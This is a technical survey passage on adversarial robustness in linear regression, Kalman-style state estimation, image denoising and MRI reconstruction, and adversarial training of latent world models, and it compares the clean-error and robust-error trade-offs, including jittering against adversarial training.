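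Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, proved that this threshold is exactly √(2/π) and that the best weight is zero at radii of √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 and above. Between the two thresholds the best weight falls continuously, reaching 0.5 at a radius of 1. That weight raises the clean error from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the adversarial error from 1 to 0.90.

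Noise removes the lower threshold. The residuals at *w* = 1 now have an average size of 0.8σ, and a small shrinkage *h* increases them only in proportion to *h*². The last two terms of *R*, however, fall in proportion to *h*, so some shrinkage pays at any positive radius. For σ = 0.5, the clean error at the true weight is 0.250, and minimising *R* numerically gives these values:

| Radius | Best weight | Clean error at best weight | Adversarial error at *w* = 1 | Adversarial error at best weight |
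|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.252 | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.258 | 0.450 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.323 | 0.899 | 0.787 |
| 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.931 | 2.048 | 1.231 |

At a radius of 0.2, the clean error rises by 3.3% and the adversarial error falls by 2.4%. For small radii, both changes are roughly proportional to ε², so halving the radius cuts each to about a quarter. At a radius of 1, the model's predictions barely depend on its input, and its adversarial error of 1.231 is only slightly below the 1.25 from always predicting zero.

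Whether the threshold exists also depends on how the error is defined. Xing and colleagues compare the perturbed prediction with the noise-free value of the outcome, so their threshold remains even when the training data are noisy. Adversarial training compares the perturbed prediction with the recorded outcome, which includes noise, so the true weight is never optimal.

### Inputs with unequal variances

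With several independent inputs, each with its own standard deviation *d*ⱼ and true weight *w*ⱼ, the noise-free threshold for a Euclidean radius becomes

$$\epsilon_1 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \, \sqrt{ \frac{\sum_j w_j^2}{\sum_j w_j^2 / d_j^2} } .$$

An input that varies little lowers the threshold sharply. For two inputs with true weights of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.11 instead of 0.8. It falls because the adversary can move the second input by more than its usual variation, while the model gains little from using that input.

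Above the threshold, the best robust weights are those of a ridge regression. The regression multiplies each true weight by *d*ⱼ²/(*d*ⱼ² + λ), where λ depends on the radius. With λ = 0.1, the first weight in the example keeps 91% of its size and the second only 9%.

Robust weights are harder to estimate than the true weights because they also depend on the variances and correlations of the inputs, which any finite sample determines only approximately. Without noise, ordinary least squares recovers *p* true weights exactly from *p* records. Xing and colleagues proved that, in general, the squared error of estimated robust weights can't shrink faster than *p*/*n* for *n* records, even without noise. Inputs without recorded outcomes help because they provide information about the variances. The researchers therefore propose estimating the true weights and the covariance matrix by standard methods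 and then calculating the robust weights from them.

The same ridge solution appears when a model trains adversarially on a stream of records, taking one gradient step for each. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, showed that if this process converges, it ends at the solution of a ridge regression whose penalty is determined by the training itself. On noise-free data, adversarial least squares can't approach its optimum steadily with any constant step size, although ordinary least squares can. Even at the true weights, the attack gives every record a nonzero error, so each record still moves the weights.

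### The best attainable trade-off

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) worked out how low the adversarial error can be for each level of clean error. They assume *p* independent standard normal inputs, a linear outcome with Gaussian noise, and an attack with a limited Euclidean norm. To find the curve of best combinations, they minimise

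$$\lambda \cdot \text{clean error} + \text{adversarial error}$$

for every λ from zero upwards. A large λ favours clean accuracy, and λ = 0 gives the most robust model.

Every point on this curve is a shrunken copy of the true weight vector, so only its length changes. The one-variable formula therefore describes the problem with *p* inputs too, once the errors are divided by *p*. In the case that Javanmard and colleagues plot, the noise variance and the squared length of the true weights are both 1 after this division, and the radius is 0.5. Their formulas give these combinations:

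| Share of true weights kept | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| 52% | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The last row is the most robust linear model. Shrinking the weights by a quarter achieves nearly four fifths of the possible reduction in adversarial error, with about a quarter of that model's increase in clean error. Standard adversarial training minimises adversarial error alone, so it leads to the model in the last row and the full increase in clean error.

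No amount of data removes this conflict, because the calculation already assumes that the true weights are known. With unlimited data, adversarial training can reach every point on the curve, but only if the training radius can differ from the attack radius. The 75% compromise, for example, requires a training radius smaller than the attacker's.

### When robustness improves clean accuracy

With few records per parameter, adversarial training can also lower the clean error. Least squares fits some of the noise, so with *n* records and *p* parameters its clean error exceeds the noise variance by about 1/(*n*/*p* − 1) times that variance. The excess equals the noise variance with two records per parameter and is a ninth of it with ten. Adversarial training shrinks the weights, which reduces this excess, so the possible gain is much larger with two records per parameter than with ten.

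Javanmard and colleagues calculated the outcome of training as *n* and *p* grow at any fixed ratio. Both errors depend only on the length of the trained weight vector and its distance from the true one. A theorem about Gaussian matrices reduces the problem of calculating these two quantities from *p* unknowns to five. The predictions closely matched the results of gradient descent on simulated data with 1,000 parameters.

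With fewer records than parameters, the clean error fell as the training radius grew from small to moderate values, most steeply when there were almost as many records as parameters. The improvement came from radii above the point where the model stops fitting the training data exactly. With more records than parameters, the improvement was smaller. At ten records per parameter, the clean error barely changed at first as the radius grew, then rose quickly.

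The ratio also affects the choice of model size. Without adversarial training, the clean error peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of records, because the model can only just fit the data and needs extreme weights to do it. The error falls again as parameters are added, a pattern known as double descent. With adversarial training, the peak remains but moves towards larger models as the radius grows. Model sizes may therefore rank differently at different radii.

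### An adversary that shifts the whole distribution

The adversary of Stefansson and colleagues could give each record its own radius. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) studies the case *q* = 2 of this family, with a Euclidean norm and the true distribution in place of the records. The outcomes stay fixed, and only the root mean square displacement has to stay within ε. The test distribution must therefore lie within a Wasserstein distance of ε from the training distribution, where the distance is the smallest root mean square displacement that turns one distribution into the other.

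The adversary now moves each input in proportion to its residual, and the adversarial error becomes

$$\big( s + \epsilon \|w\|_2 \big)^2 .$$

Multiplied out, it differs from the earlier formula only in that the factor √(2/π) is missing from the middle term.

For the one-variable example with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the adversarial error at the true weight is 0.49 instead of 0.45. The best weight is 0.90, which raises the clean error by 4.2% and lowers the adversarial error by 2.9%. As long as the best weight is above zero, the clean error is

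$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\epsilon^2} ,$$

so its relative increase doesn't depend on the noise level. Without noise, the true weight stays optimal up to a radius of 1, and beyond that the best weight jumps straight to zero.

Mehrabi and colleagues also allowed correlated inputs. In simulations with ten inputs, stronger correlation first raised and then lowered both the clean and adversarial errors of the most robust model. Correlation did not change either error for the model with the lowest clean error, because that model always uses the true weights, and its adversarial error depends only on their length and the noise.

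The same study includes a classification problem in which the same linear classifier has both the lowest clean error and the lowest adversarial error. The two classes form round Gaussian clouds, and the attack is limited in Euclidean norm. Shrinking a classifier's weights by a positive factor doesn't change the predicted class, so it affects neither error, whereas in regression it changes the predictions.

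Mehrabi and colleagues found that the trade-off persists in more flexible models. They used random-feature models, which are neural networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The models learned a random quadratic function of ten inputs from 500,000 noisy samples. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 hidden units lowered both the standard and the adversarial error, but the range between the most accurate and the most robust model did not shrink. The calculation uses an approximation of the adversarial error that holds only for small radii, so the result may not extend to strong attacks.

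### Smooth functions of unknown form

The minimax analysis of Peng and Yang doesn't assume a linear relation, only that the true function has smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that moving the input by *r* changes the function by at most a constant times *r* to the power β. At β = 1 the slope is bounded, and at β = 2 the slope itself also changes at a bounded rate. With *d* inputs and *n* records, the lowest adversarial squared error that any method can guarantee, the sum of an attack term and the ordinary error rate, is of the order

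$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} ,$$

where *r* is the perturbation radius.

The attack term remains even if the model is perfect. For the function *f*(*x*) = *x*, moving the input by *r* moves the correct prediction by *r*, which counts as a squared error of *r*² because the target is held fixed. The ε² in the noise-free example arises in the same way.

Setting the two terms equal gives the critical radius above which the attack term dominates. With two inputs and 10,000 records, ignoring constant factors, this radius is 0.05 for β = 0.5, 0.1 for β = 1, 0.05 for β = 2 and 0.025 for β = 4. Below β = 1, more smoothness makes the attack less effective. Above β = 1, the attack term stays at *r*² while the estimation error keeps falling, so the attack term dominates at a smaller radius.

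Peng and Yang also constructed a method that achieves this rate. It divides the input space into cells and fits a polynomial to the records around the centre of each cell. The usual size of the fitting region works against weak attacks, but for strong attacks the region has to grow in proportion to *r* so that the prediction averages over at least the distance that the adversary can move. A version that doesn't require β or *r* to be known loses at most a logarithmic factor. It is still not known whether adversarial training also achieves the best rate.

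### Why an exact fit is fragile

Low average error on clean data doesn't imply robustness to even tiny perturbations. A model can be accurate almost everywhere but have large errors in very narrow regions that random test points almost never fall in. An adversary can move an input into the nearest such region.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, explain that models that fit noisy training data exactly have spikes at the training inputs, where the prediction reproduces the noise in the data. An adversary who can reach several training inputs chooses the one with the largest noise. Some of these models achieve the best possible convergence rate for clean error because their spikes are too narrow to affect the average much, but their adversarial error is far above the optimum and may not shrink at all as data accumulate.

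More data can make a model that fits the recorded outcomes exactly less robust. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the radius is 0.001. With 100 records, an adversary has on average 0.2 recorded inputs within reach. With 10,000 records it has 20, and the largest noise among them is typically about twice the standard deviation. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The effect disappears if the model is allowed to miss the recorded outcomes by enough to smooth out the noise.

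The theorem applies when the number of inputs is fixed, so that records crowd together as more are added. In the wheat-genome experiment, with thousands of inputs and 252 training records, neighbouring records are much further apart, and a perturbation may not be large enough to reach the spikes. Exact fits can still be fragile there for other reasons. Peng and Yang cite a result by Donhauser and colleagues that, in linear models, the interpolator with the smallest Euclidean norm had a higher adversarial error than regularised models.

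### Estimating the state of a system

For a dynamical system, the cost of robustness depends on how well the sensors reveal its state. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, studied a system whose state *s* follows

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + \text{noise}, \qquad y_t = C s_t + \text{noise} .$$

The task is to estimate a system's state from a series of measurements *y*, using known matrices *A* for the dynamics and *C* for the sensors. With Gaussian noise, the most accurate method is the Kalman filter, which computes a weighted sum of the measurements. The adversary may add a perturbation with Euclidean norm at most ε to the whole series. It is correct to keep the target fixed, because tampering with a sensor doesn't change the system's true state.

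The state has several coordinates, so the simple formula for one output doesn't apply. Under the Euclidean norm, the worst perturbation can still be computed exactly by decomposing the filter's weight matrix and solving an equation with one unknown. Zhang and colleagues used this computation to train robust filters by gradient descent.

Their measure of how visible the state is, the observability gramian, is

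$$W = \sum_t (A^t)^\top C^\top C A^t .$$

For an initial state *s*, the number *s*ᵀ*Ws* is the sum of the squared measurements that this state would produce without noise. If *W* has a small eigenvalue, changing the state along some direction barely affects the measurements. The filter then has to amplify the measurements to estimate the state along that direction, which also amplifies any tampering.

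When the readings are exact, a perturbation of them can grow in the estimated state by a factor of at most one divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of *W*. For example, if a cart has only a position sensor, its velocity is the difference between two readings divided by the time τ between them. For τ = 1 the smallest eigenvalue is 0.38 and the factor is 1.6, while for τ = 0.1 the eigenvalue is 0.005 and the factor is 14. If the readings are noisy, the Kalman filter gives them less weight, which also makes it less sensitive to tampering.

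Zhang and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the gap between the Kalman filter's adversarial and clean errors. The lower bound rises when all eigenvalues of *W* are small, and the upper bound falls when the smallest eigenvalue is large. They then computed the full trade-off between the two errors for a rotating system with one sensor and a radius of 0.5. As the smallest eigenvalue fell from 1.22 to 0.81 and then 0.58, both errors rose and the most accurate and most robust filters moved further apart. A small neural network, tested on a different system, gave roughly the same trade-off as the linear filter, although PGD may have underestimated the network's adversarial error.

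The researchers also tested the robust filter on a sensor that drifted up and down in a regular wave, a disturbance that no adversary had optimised. The robust filter had a substantially lower error than the Kalman filter, which remained the best when the only disturbance was Gaussian noise. An H-infinity filter, which is designed purely for the worst case, was too cautious in both tests. A mixed design performed almost as well as the robust filter under drift, but the researchers had tuned it for that test.

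These bounds describe how vulnerable an ordinary filter is. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds the clean cost of the robust design itself, for predicting the next state and for controlling the system. The adversary disturbs the system at every step and is penalized by γ² per unit of squared disturbance, so a larger γ means a weaker attack. For control, the extra clean cost shrinks in proportion to 1/γ⁴ once γ is large, so doubling γ then divides it by about 16.

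In control, the corresponding property is controllability, which measures how strongly the actions can move the state in each direction. The upper bound on the clean cost rises when the actions can move the state only weakly in some direction, and the lower bound rises when disturbances can easily move the system under its ordinary controller. For state prediction, Lee and colleagues found similar bounds with observability in place of controllability. In their simulations of controllers using noisy measurements, poor observability and poor controllability reinforced each other, and robustness reduced clean performance most when a system had both.

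## Image denoising: adversarial training compared with random noise

Adversarial training of a neural network takes a lot of computation because every update needs a new attack on the current network. Jittering, which adds random noise to the training inputs, takes almost no extra computation, but it gave the image classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues little protection. It works much better in image denoising. Krainovic and colleagues proved that, for a linear denoiser, the right amount of random noise leads to the same solution as adversarial training. Neural networks trained to denoise photographs were also about equally robust under both methods. The two methods are no longer equivalent when the measurement weakens some parts of the image more than others, as blurring does.

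### Project, then shrink

An image with *n* pixel values is a point in *n*-dimensional space. In the simplified model of Krainovic and colleagues, every noise-free image *x* lies in a known subspace with *d* dimensions. If all images are mixtures of 100 fixed patterns, for example, then *d* is 100 however many pixels there are. The denoiser *f* receives the image plus random noise *z* and a perturbation δ, and adversarial training solves

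$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,z} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \| f(x+z+\delta) - x \|_2^2 \Big] .$$

The original image stays the target, like the true state in the previous section's estimation problem.

The energy of a signal is its squared Euclidean length. Let *S* be the average energy of the images, which is spread evenly over the *d* dimensions of the subspace. The noise is spread evenly over all *n* dimensions, so only a fraction *d*/*n* of its energy lies in the subspace. Let *N* be the noise energy in the subspace.

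The best linear denoiser first projects the input onto the subspace, which removes everything that can't be part of an image. It then multiplies the result by a shrinkage factor

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{S+N} \left( S - \frac{\epsilon \sqrt{SN}}{\sqrt{S+N-\epsilon^2}} \right)$$

if ε² is below *S*, and by zero otherwise. With ε = 0 this is *S*/(*S* + *N*), the usual least-squares factor. Once ε² reaches *S*, the adversary has enough energy to cancel a typical image, and a blank output is the best choice. The proof covers linear denoisers in the limit of large *d*, and the same denoiser is close to optimal when *d* is finite.

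For any shrinkage factor, the clean error is (1 − α)²*S* + α²*N*. The first term is the part of the image lost to shrinkage, and the second is the noise that remains. The worst perturbation points in the direction of the existing reconstruction error, which gives

$$\text{adversarial error} = \big( \sqrt{\text{clean error}} + \epsilon \alpha \big)^2 .$$

This has the same form as the error under the distribution-shifting adversary in the previous section. The factor √(2/π) from ordinary linear regression is missing because, in many dimensions, the reconstruction error has almost the same length for every image.

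### The trade-off in numbers

At the optimal shrinkage factor, the clean error simplifies to

$$\frac{SN}{S+N-\epsilon^2} ,$$

which grows with the radius, much as on the trade-off curves for linear regression. The table uses a signal energy of 1 and an in-subspace noise energy of 0.1. With *S* = 1, the first column is also the perturbation's energy as a share of the signal's.

| ε² | Shrinkage factor | Clean error | Adversarial error, ordinary denoiser | Adversarial error, robust denoiser |
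|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.092 | 0.154 | 0.153 |
| 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.100 | 0.347 | 0.331 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.118 | 0.572 | 0.518 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.167 | 0.892 | 0.749 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.500 | 1.355 | 0.982 |

At ε = 0.5 (the row for ε² = 0.25), the clean error rises by 29%, from 0.091 to 0.118, and the adversarial error falls by 9%, from 0.572 to 0.518. The only defence in this model is to shrink the output, which removes part of the image along with the perturbation. At ε² = 0.9, the robust denoiser is barely better than a blank output, which has an error of 1 under any perturbation.

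Without noise, α stays at 1 for every ε² below *S* and then drops to zero, the same jump as under the distribution-shifting adversary.

### Why random noise gives the same denoiser

Jittering replaces the worst perturbation with fresh Gaussian noise in each training step. Let *J* be the part of this noise's energy that lies in the subspace. The best linear denoiser still projects and shrinks, now by

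$$\alpha = \frac{S}{S+N+J} .$$

In this model, the signal and the noise have no preferred direction within the subspace. Neither an adversary nor random noise gives the denoiser a reason to treat one direction differently from another, so both kinds of training only have to choose α. As *J* grows from zero, the factor falls from its ordinary value towards zero and passes through every value in between. For any radius with ε² below *S*, one noise level therefore gives exactly the robust denoiser. Setting the two factors equal yields

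$$J = \frac{\epsilon^2 N + \epsilon \sqrt{SN(S+N-\epsilon^2)}}{S-\epsilon^2} .$$

In the example with ε = 0.5, *J* is 0.228, and 1/(1 + 0.1 + 0.228) is again 0.75.

Adversarial training and training with random noise (jittering) have the same solution, but at that solution the jittering loss is 0.247 and the adversarial error is 0.518. The jittering loss is lower because random noise rarely points in the direction of the reconstruction error. A low jittering loss is therefore not evidence that a denoiser is robust to attack, and robustness has to be measured separately.

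The jittering noise must also be larger than the attack. If the subspace contains a tenth of all dimensions, the noise needs a total energy of 2.28 to put 0.228 into the subspace, which is about nine times the adversary's 0.25. Noise with the adversary's energy would put only 0.025 into the subspace and lower the adversarial error from 0.572 to 0.558, about a quarter of the possible reduction. Someone who sets the noise to the expected size of the attack may therefore wrongly conclude that jittering doesn't work.

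### Why the equivalence fails for blurred or incomplete measurements

In deblurring or medical imaging, the input is *y* = *Ax* + *z*, where the matrix *A* describes the blur or the scanner. Within the subspace, *A* scales the image along *d* perpendicular directions by factors λ₁ to λ_d, its singular values. A blur leaves broad shapes almost unchanged (λ near 1) and nearly erases fine detail (λ near 0). Fully restoring a component requires dividing by its λ, which also amplifies any perturbation in that direction, as in the Kalman filter of the previous section.

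With jittering, the estimator restores the following share of component *i*:

$$\frac{S\lambda_i^2}{S\lambda_i^2 + N + J} .$$

The single number *J* sets the shares for all components, so noise strong enough to protect the weak ones also shrinks the strong ones. An adversary with limited energy concentrates it where it does the most damage, so the best defence is also selective. Krainovic and colleagues derived a formula for that defence. Without measurement noise, the defence restores a share min(1, κλᵢ²) of component *i*, where κ depends on the radius. The estimator restores components above a certain strength completely and shrinks only the weaker ones.

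Suppose half of a signal energy of 1 lies in directions with λ = 1 and half in directions with λ = 0.2. There is no noise, and the perturbation has an energy of 0.1. The formulas then give these results:

| Estimator | Strong components restored | Weak components restored | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inversion | 100% | 100% | 0 | 2.50 |
| Jittering at the best noise level | 71% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.69 |
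| Optimal robust estimator | 100% | 4% | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Exact inversion multiplies the energy of a perturbation in the weak directions by 25. Jittering removes most of this vulnerability, but it loses almost 30% of each strong component, and its adversarial error is 19% above the optimum at about the same clean error. If all singular values are equal, there is only one shrinkage factor to choose, and jittering is again equivalent to adversarial training.

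The formula for the optimal estimator is a conjecture, because its derivation swaps the order of an average and a minimisation without proof. In simulations with a 50-dimensional subspace, adversarial training reached essentially the error that the formula predicts. For a measurement whose singular values decline evenly, the gap between jittering and the optimum was small compared with the improvement over ordinary training.

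### The experiments with neural networks

Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-nets, convolutional networks that reduce an image to a coarse summary and expand it again to full size. They used ordinary training, adversarial training and jittering on three tasks:

- **Denoising.** The network removes Gaussian noise from colour photographs. It has 120,000 parameters and trains on 34,000 crops of 128 × 128 pixels. The test set contains 2,000 photographs at their original size.
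- **Deconvolution.** The same type of network, trained on the same photographs, removes a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels as well as noise.
- **Accelerated MRI.** A network with 480,000 parameters reconstructs images of knees from a quarter of the usual measurements, which shortens the scan. The training set has about 31,000 image slices, and the adversary alters the scanner's frequency measurements, not the finished image.

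The attack was PGD in the Euclidean norm, starting from a perturbation of zero. Each step had length 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, so that the perturbation could reach the edge of the allowed ball and move along it.

They stated each radius ε as a share of signal energy, meaning ε² divided by the average energy of the noise-free measurement. This makes radii comparable between images of different sizes and brightness. Because energy is a squared length, a share of 0.03 allows a perturbation 17% as long as the measurement, and a share of 0.3 allows one 55% as long. The experiments went up to 0.3 for photographs and 0.03 for MRI. They call this the practically interesting range but do not derive it from the errors of a particular camera or scanner. In denoising, the linear theory predicts a blank output at a share of 1, and the adversarially trained U-nets began to produce one at about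 that share.

For denoising, jittering matched adversarial training in adversarial error across the whole range of perturbation radii. It also had lower clean error, and the gap grew with the radius. The linear theory doesn't predict this gap, because it implies that both methods produce the same denoiser.

Ordinary networks were fairly robust in denoising but much more sensitive in the other two tasks. In deconvolution, a perturbation with 0.1% of the measurement's energy, or about 3% of its norm, visibly damaged their output. Jittering lowered the adversarial error considerably in both of those tasks, but less than adversarial training did. This gap in deconvolution fits the linear analysis, since a blur has very unequal singular values.

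Jittering also produced smoother images than adversarial training at large radii, most clearly in deconvolution. Any robust method probably has to smooth images to some extent. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) proved in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* that the more natural a restoration method's images look and the better they agree with the measurements, the more sensitive the method must be to changes in its input. The required sensitivity grows without limit as both properties approach perfection.

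### Computing cost and the choice of noise level

On one graphics processor, training a denoiser took 3.0 hours with either ordinary training or jittering, and 12.2 hours with adversarial training. This fourfold increase is consistent with the attack's three PGD steps, since *K* steps require *K* + 1 gradient computations. Memory use was nearly the same for all three methods.

The comparison leaves out the search for the noise level. Krainovic and colleagues trained networks at a grid of levels and chose the best one for each radius on validation images, so training at four noise levels takes as much computation as one adversarial training run. The same jittered networks can be used for every radius, but adversarial training needs a new network for each. For denoising, the formula for *J* predicted the best levels well when the researchers assumed a subspace of 32,000 dimensions out of 49,152.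 The formula does not apply to the other tasks, so they require the search.

They also tested two penalties that are equivalent to jittering in the linear model. Weight decay penalises large network parameters and gave higher clean and adversarial errors than jittering. Jacobian regularization penalises the slopes of the output with respect to the input. It was about as robust as jittering and smoothed the images less, but its clean error was slightly higher and each pass through the data took four times as long. In a linear denoiser the parameters are the slopes, so penalising either has the same effect. In a deep network the slopes depend on how the parameters of many layers combine, so small parameters don't guarantee small slopes.

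### Later tests of jittering

Results on jittering already conflicted before this work. Krainovic and colleagues cite one study in which jittering made networks for tomography and compressed measurements more robust, and another in which a deblurring network trained with noise remained sensitive to maximum-norm attacks.

Guan and Davenport (2024), in *SGD Jittering*, compared the methods on a different kind of network, a loop-unrolling network, which reconstructs an image in several steps. Each step uses the known measurement matrix to bring the image closer to the data and a small neural network to correct the image. They tested seismic deconvolution, which recovers rock layers from the echoes of artificial waves, and MRI of the knee at the same fourfold acceleration. They also proposed SGD jittering, which adds the noise to the correction at each step instead of to the input.

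The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better and a gain of 3 dB halves the squared error. The attacks have a Euclidean radius of 1. The last column is for scans of a knee with a tumour, a feature absent from the training data.

| Training | Seismic, clean | Seismic, attacked | MRI, clean | MRI, attacked | MRI, tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.64 | 28.85 | 28.21 | 25.68 | 29.92 |
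| Adversarial | 33.50 | 30.27 | 27.68 | 27.17 | 27.74 |
| Jittering | 32.92 | 30.10 | 28.18 | 25.05 | 29.97 |
| SGD jittering | 35.10 | 29.89 | 28.22 | 26.77 | 30.36 |

On the seismic data, jittering was almost as robust as adversarial training, but it raised the clean squared error by about 49%, compared with 30% for adversarial training. Krainovic and colleagues found the opposite order for denoising. On MRI, jittering barely reduced clean accuracy, but it scored lower under attack than ordinary training did. On a second measure, which compares local image structure, jittering scored slightly higher under attack than ordinary training (0.42 against 0.38) but far lower than adversarial training (0.55).

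These results contradict a general claim that random noise can replace the adversary, but not the theorem, which covers only linear denoising. The evidence against jittering on MRI is weakened by the possibility that the network was trained with too little noise, since its clean accuracy and vulnerability are both close to those of ordinary training. A higher noise level might have produced results closer to the seismic ones.

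SGD jittering had the best clean scores on both tasks and kept most of the robustness of adversarial training. Guan and Davenport proved that, in denoising, it beats ordinary training under small random perturbations. They showed its advantage under worst-case attack only in experiments.

Adversarial training did worst on the tumour scans, more than 2 dB below ordinary training. In the seismic test it also failed to recover a faint extra rock layer that SGD jittering reproduced. A faint real feature changes the measurement in much the same way as a small perturbation, so a network trained to ignore such perturbations may remove the feature too. In a medical scan, losing such a feature could matter more than the 0.5 dB lost on ordinary clean images.

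van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, kept the adversary but restricted what it may change. It can alter the distribution of measurements for a given image, including the noise and errors in the assumed scanner model, but not the images themselves. They derived an upper bound on the worst-case error that penalises the steepest response of the reconstruction to its input. In the linear case, their trained estimator discarded all directions beyond the true dimension of the data, much like the projection step in the subspace model. On deblurring and computed tomography, it was more robust than ordinary training and than training against an adversary that may change images and measurements together.

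*Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, found no conclusive evidence that imaging networks are more sensitive to worst-case perturbations than classical reconstruction based on sparsity, so it is still uncertain how much protection they need compared with older methods. *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI* proposes a way to defend networks already in use without retraining them. The method searches a small ball around the received measurement for an input whose reconstruction is more consistent with the measurement process. This moves the extra computation from training to each scan.

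## Adversarial World Modeling: perturbing latent states and actions

Adversarial World Modeling is a training method for latent world models. Its adversary changes the actions and the feature vectors that an encoder computes from camera images, whereas the adversary in image denoising changes the pixels. Agrawal and colleagues published the method in December 2025 and revised their paper in October 2026. They use it to make gradient-based planning more reliable, so the adversary represents a planner that encounters the model's errors rather than an attacker.

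### The base model and its loss

The method fine-tunes DINO-WM, a latent world model from *DINO-WM* (2024), by continuing its training at a low learning rate. The model's encoder, DINOv2, is a general-purpose image network that divides an image into square patches and computes a feature vector for each. Together these vectors form the latent state *z*. The encoder's parameters stay frozen.

The predictor is a transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input to combine for each output. It takes the patch vectors and actions of one or more past frames and predicts the patch vectors of the next frame. A small network first maps each action to a longer vector, which the model attaches to every patch. On most tasks, consecutive frames are five actions apart, so *a* in the formulas below stands for a block of five actions.

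The training loss is the squared error between the predicted latent state and the next latent state *z*ₜ₊₁, which the encoder computes from the next recorded image. The predictor does not have to reconstruct the image itself. It is trained with teacher forcing, which means that it starts from recorded latent states rather than its own predictions. The encoder is frozen, so it cannot make the next state easy to predict by giving every image nearly the same features.

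### Why following gradients exposes errors

A gradient-based planner uses gradient descent to choose actions that reduce the distance between the predicted final state and the features of a goal image. The gradient depends on the model's derivatives with respect to its inputs, but the training loss only measures prediction error at recorded inputs, so a model can predict accurately at those inputs and still have derivatives that are useless for planning.

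Suppose a push *a* changes a cart's velocity by exactly *a*, and the data contain only the pushes 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Training might produce the model

$$f(a) = a + 0.02 \sin(20 \pi a) .$$

This model is exactly right at every recorded push and never wrong by more than 0.02, but its slope varies between −0.26 and 2.26, while the true slope is 1. A planner that takes small gradient steps from zero push toward a velocity change of 0.3 gets stuck at a push of 0.04, because the predicted velocity dips just past that point. CEM ends up close to 0.3 because it compares the predicted outcomes of whole candidates, and those predictions are nearly right.

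The ripple increases the worst-case error but not the clean error. With a perturbation radius of 0.02, the worst error at a recorded push is 0.039 with the ripple and 0.02 without it. The 0.02 that remains without the ripple comes from keeping the target fixed while the push is perturbed. Adversarial training therefore penalizes the ripple near the recorded pushes, but not in the middle of the gap between them, which the perturbations don't reach.

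Planning over several steps also requires the model to take its own predictions as input from the second step on, and these differ slightly from any latent state that the encoder would produce. Teacher forcing never trains the predictor on such inputs, and the errors can grow from step to step. Perturbing the latent states during training exposes the predictor to similar inputs, as long as the prediction errors stay within the perturbation radius.

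### The worst-case objective

Adversarial World Modeling uses the worst-case objective for dynamics models, with latent states in place of measured ones:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(z_t,\,a_t,\,z_{t+1})} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta_z\|_\infty \le \epsilon_z,\; \|\delta_a\|_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \| z_{t+1} - f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\, a_t+\delta_a) \|_2^2 \Big] .$$

The adversary perturbs the action after the small network has mapped it to a longer vector, so some altered actions don't correspond to any command the robot could execute. Similarly, many feature vectors near a real latent state don't correspond to any image. A simulator therefore can't supply the correct next state for an altered input, so the method keeps the recorded next state.

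### The algorithm step by step

Agrawal and colleagues repeat the following steps for each batch:

1. Draw *B* recorded trajectories, each with *H* actions and *H* + 1 latent states.
2. Compute the two perturbation radii from the batch.
3. Set the step size of the attack to 1.25 times the radius, separately for states and actions.
4. Draw a starting value for each perturbation uniformly between minus the radius and plus the radius.
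5. At each time step, evaluate the predictor at the perturbed state and action, and compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to both perturbations.
6. Move each coordinate by one step size in the direction of its gradient's sign. If it has left the allowed range, return it to the edge.
7. Store the perturbed state and action together with the unchanged next state.
8. After the last time step, train the predictor on the stored triples with the ordinary next-state loss.

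The radii in the second step are

$$\epsilon_a = \lambda_a \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \mathrm{std}\big(a_1^j, \ldots, a_H^j\big), \qquad \epsilon_z = \lambda_z \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{j=1}^{B} \mathrm{std}\big(z_1^j, \ldots, z_{H+1}^j\big) ,$$

where λₐ and λ_z are the scaling factors and *j* numbers the trajectories. Each standard deviation measures how much a quantity varies along one trajectory, which can be far less than its variation across the dataset. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 along one trajectory and 9, 9.5 and 10 along another. The standard deviation is 0.41 within each trajectory but 4.5 over all six values. The rule thus ties the radius to the changes that occur within a short stretch of motion. The formula does not specify how to combine the coordinates of a vector, but the objective has only one radius for all of them, so it presumably averages over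 them too.

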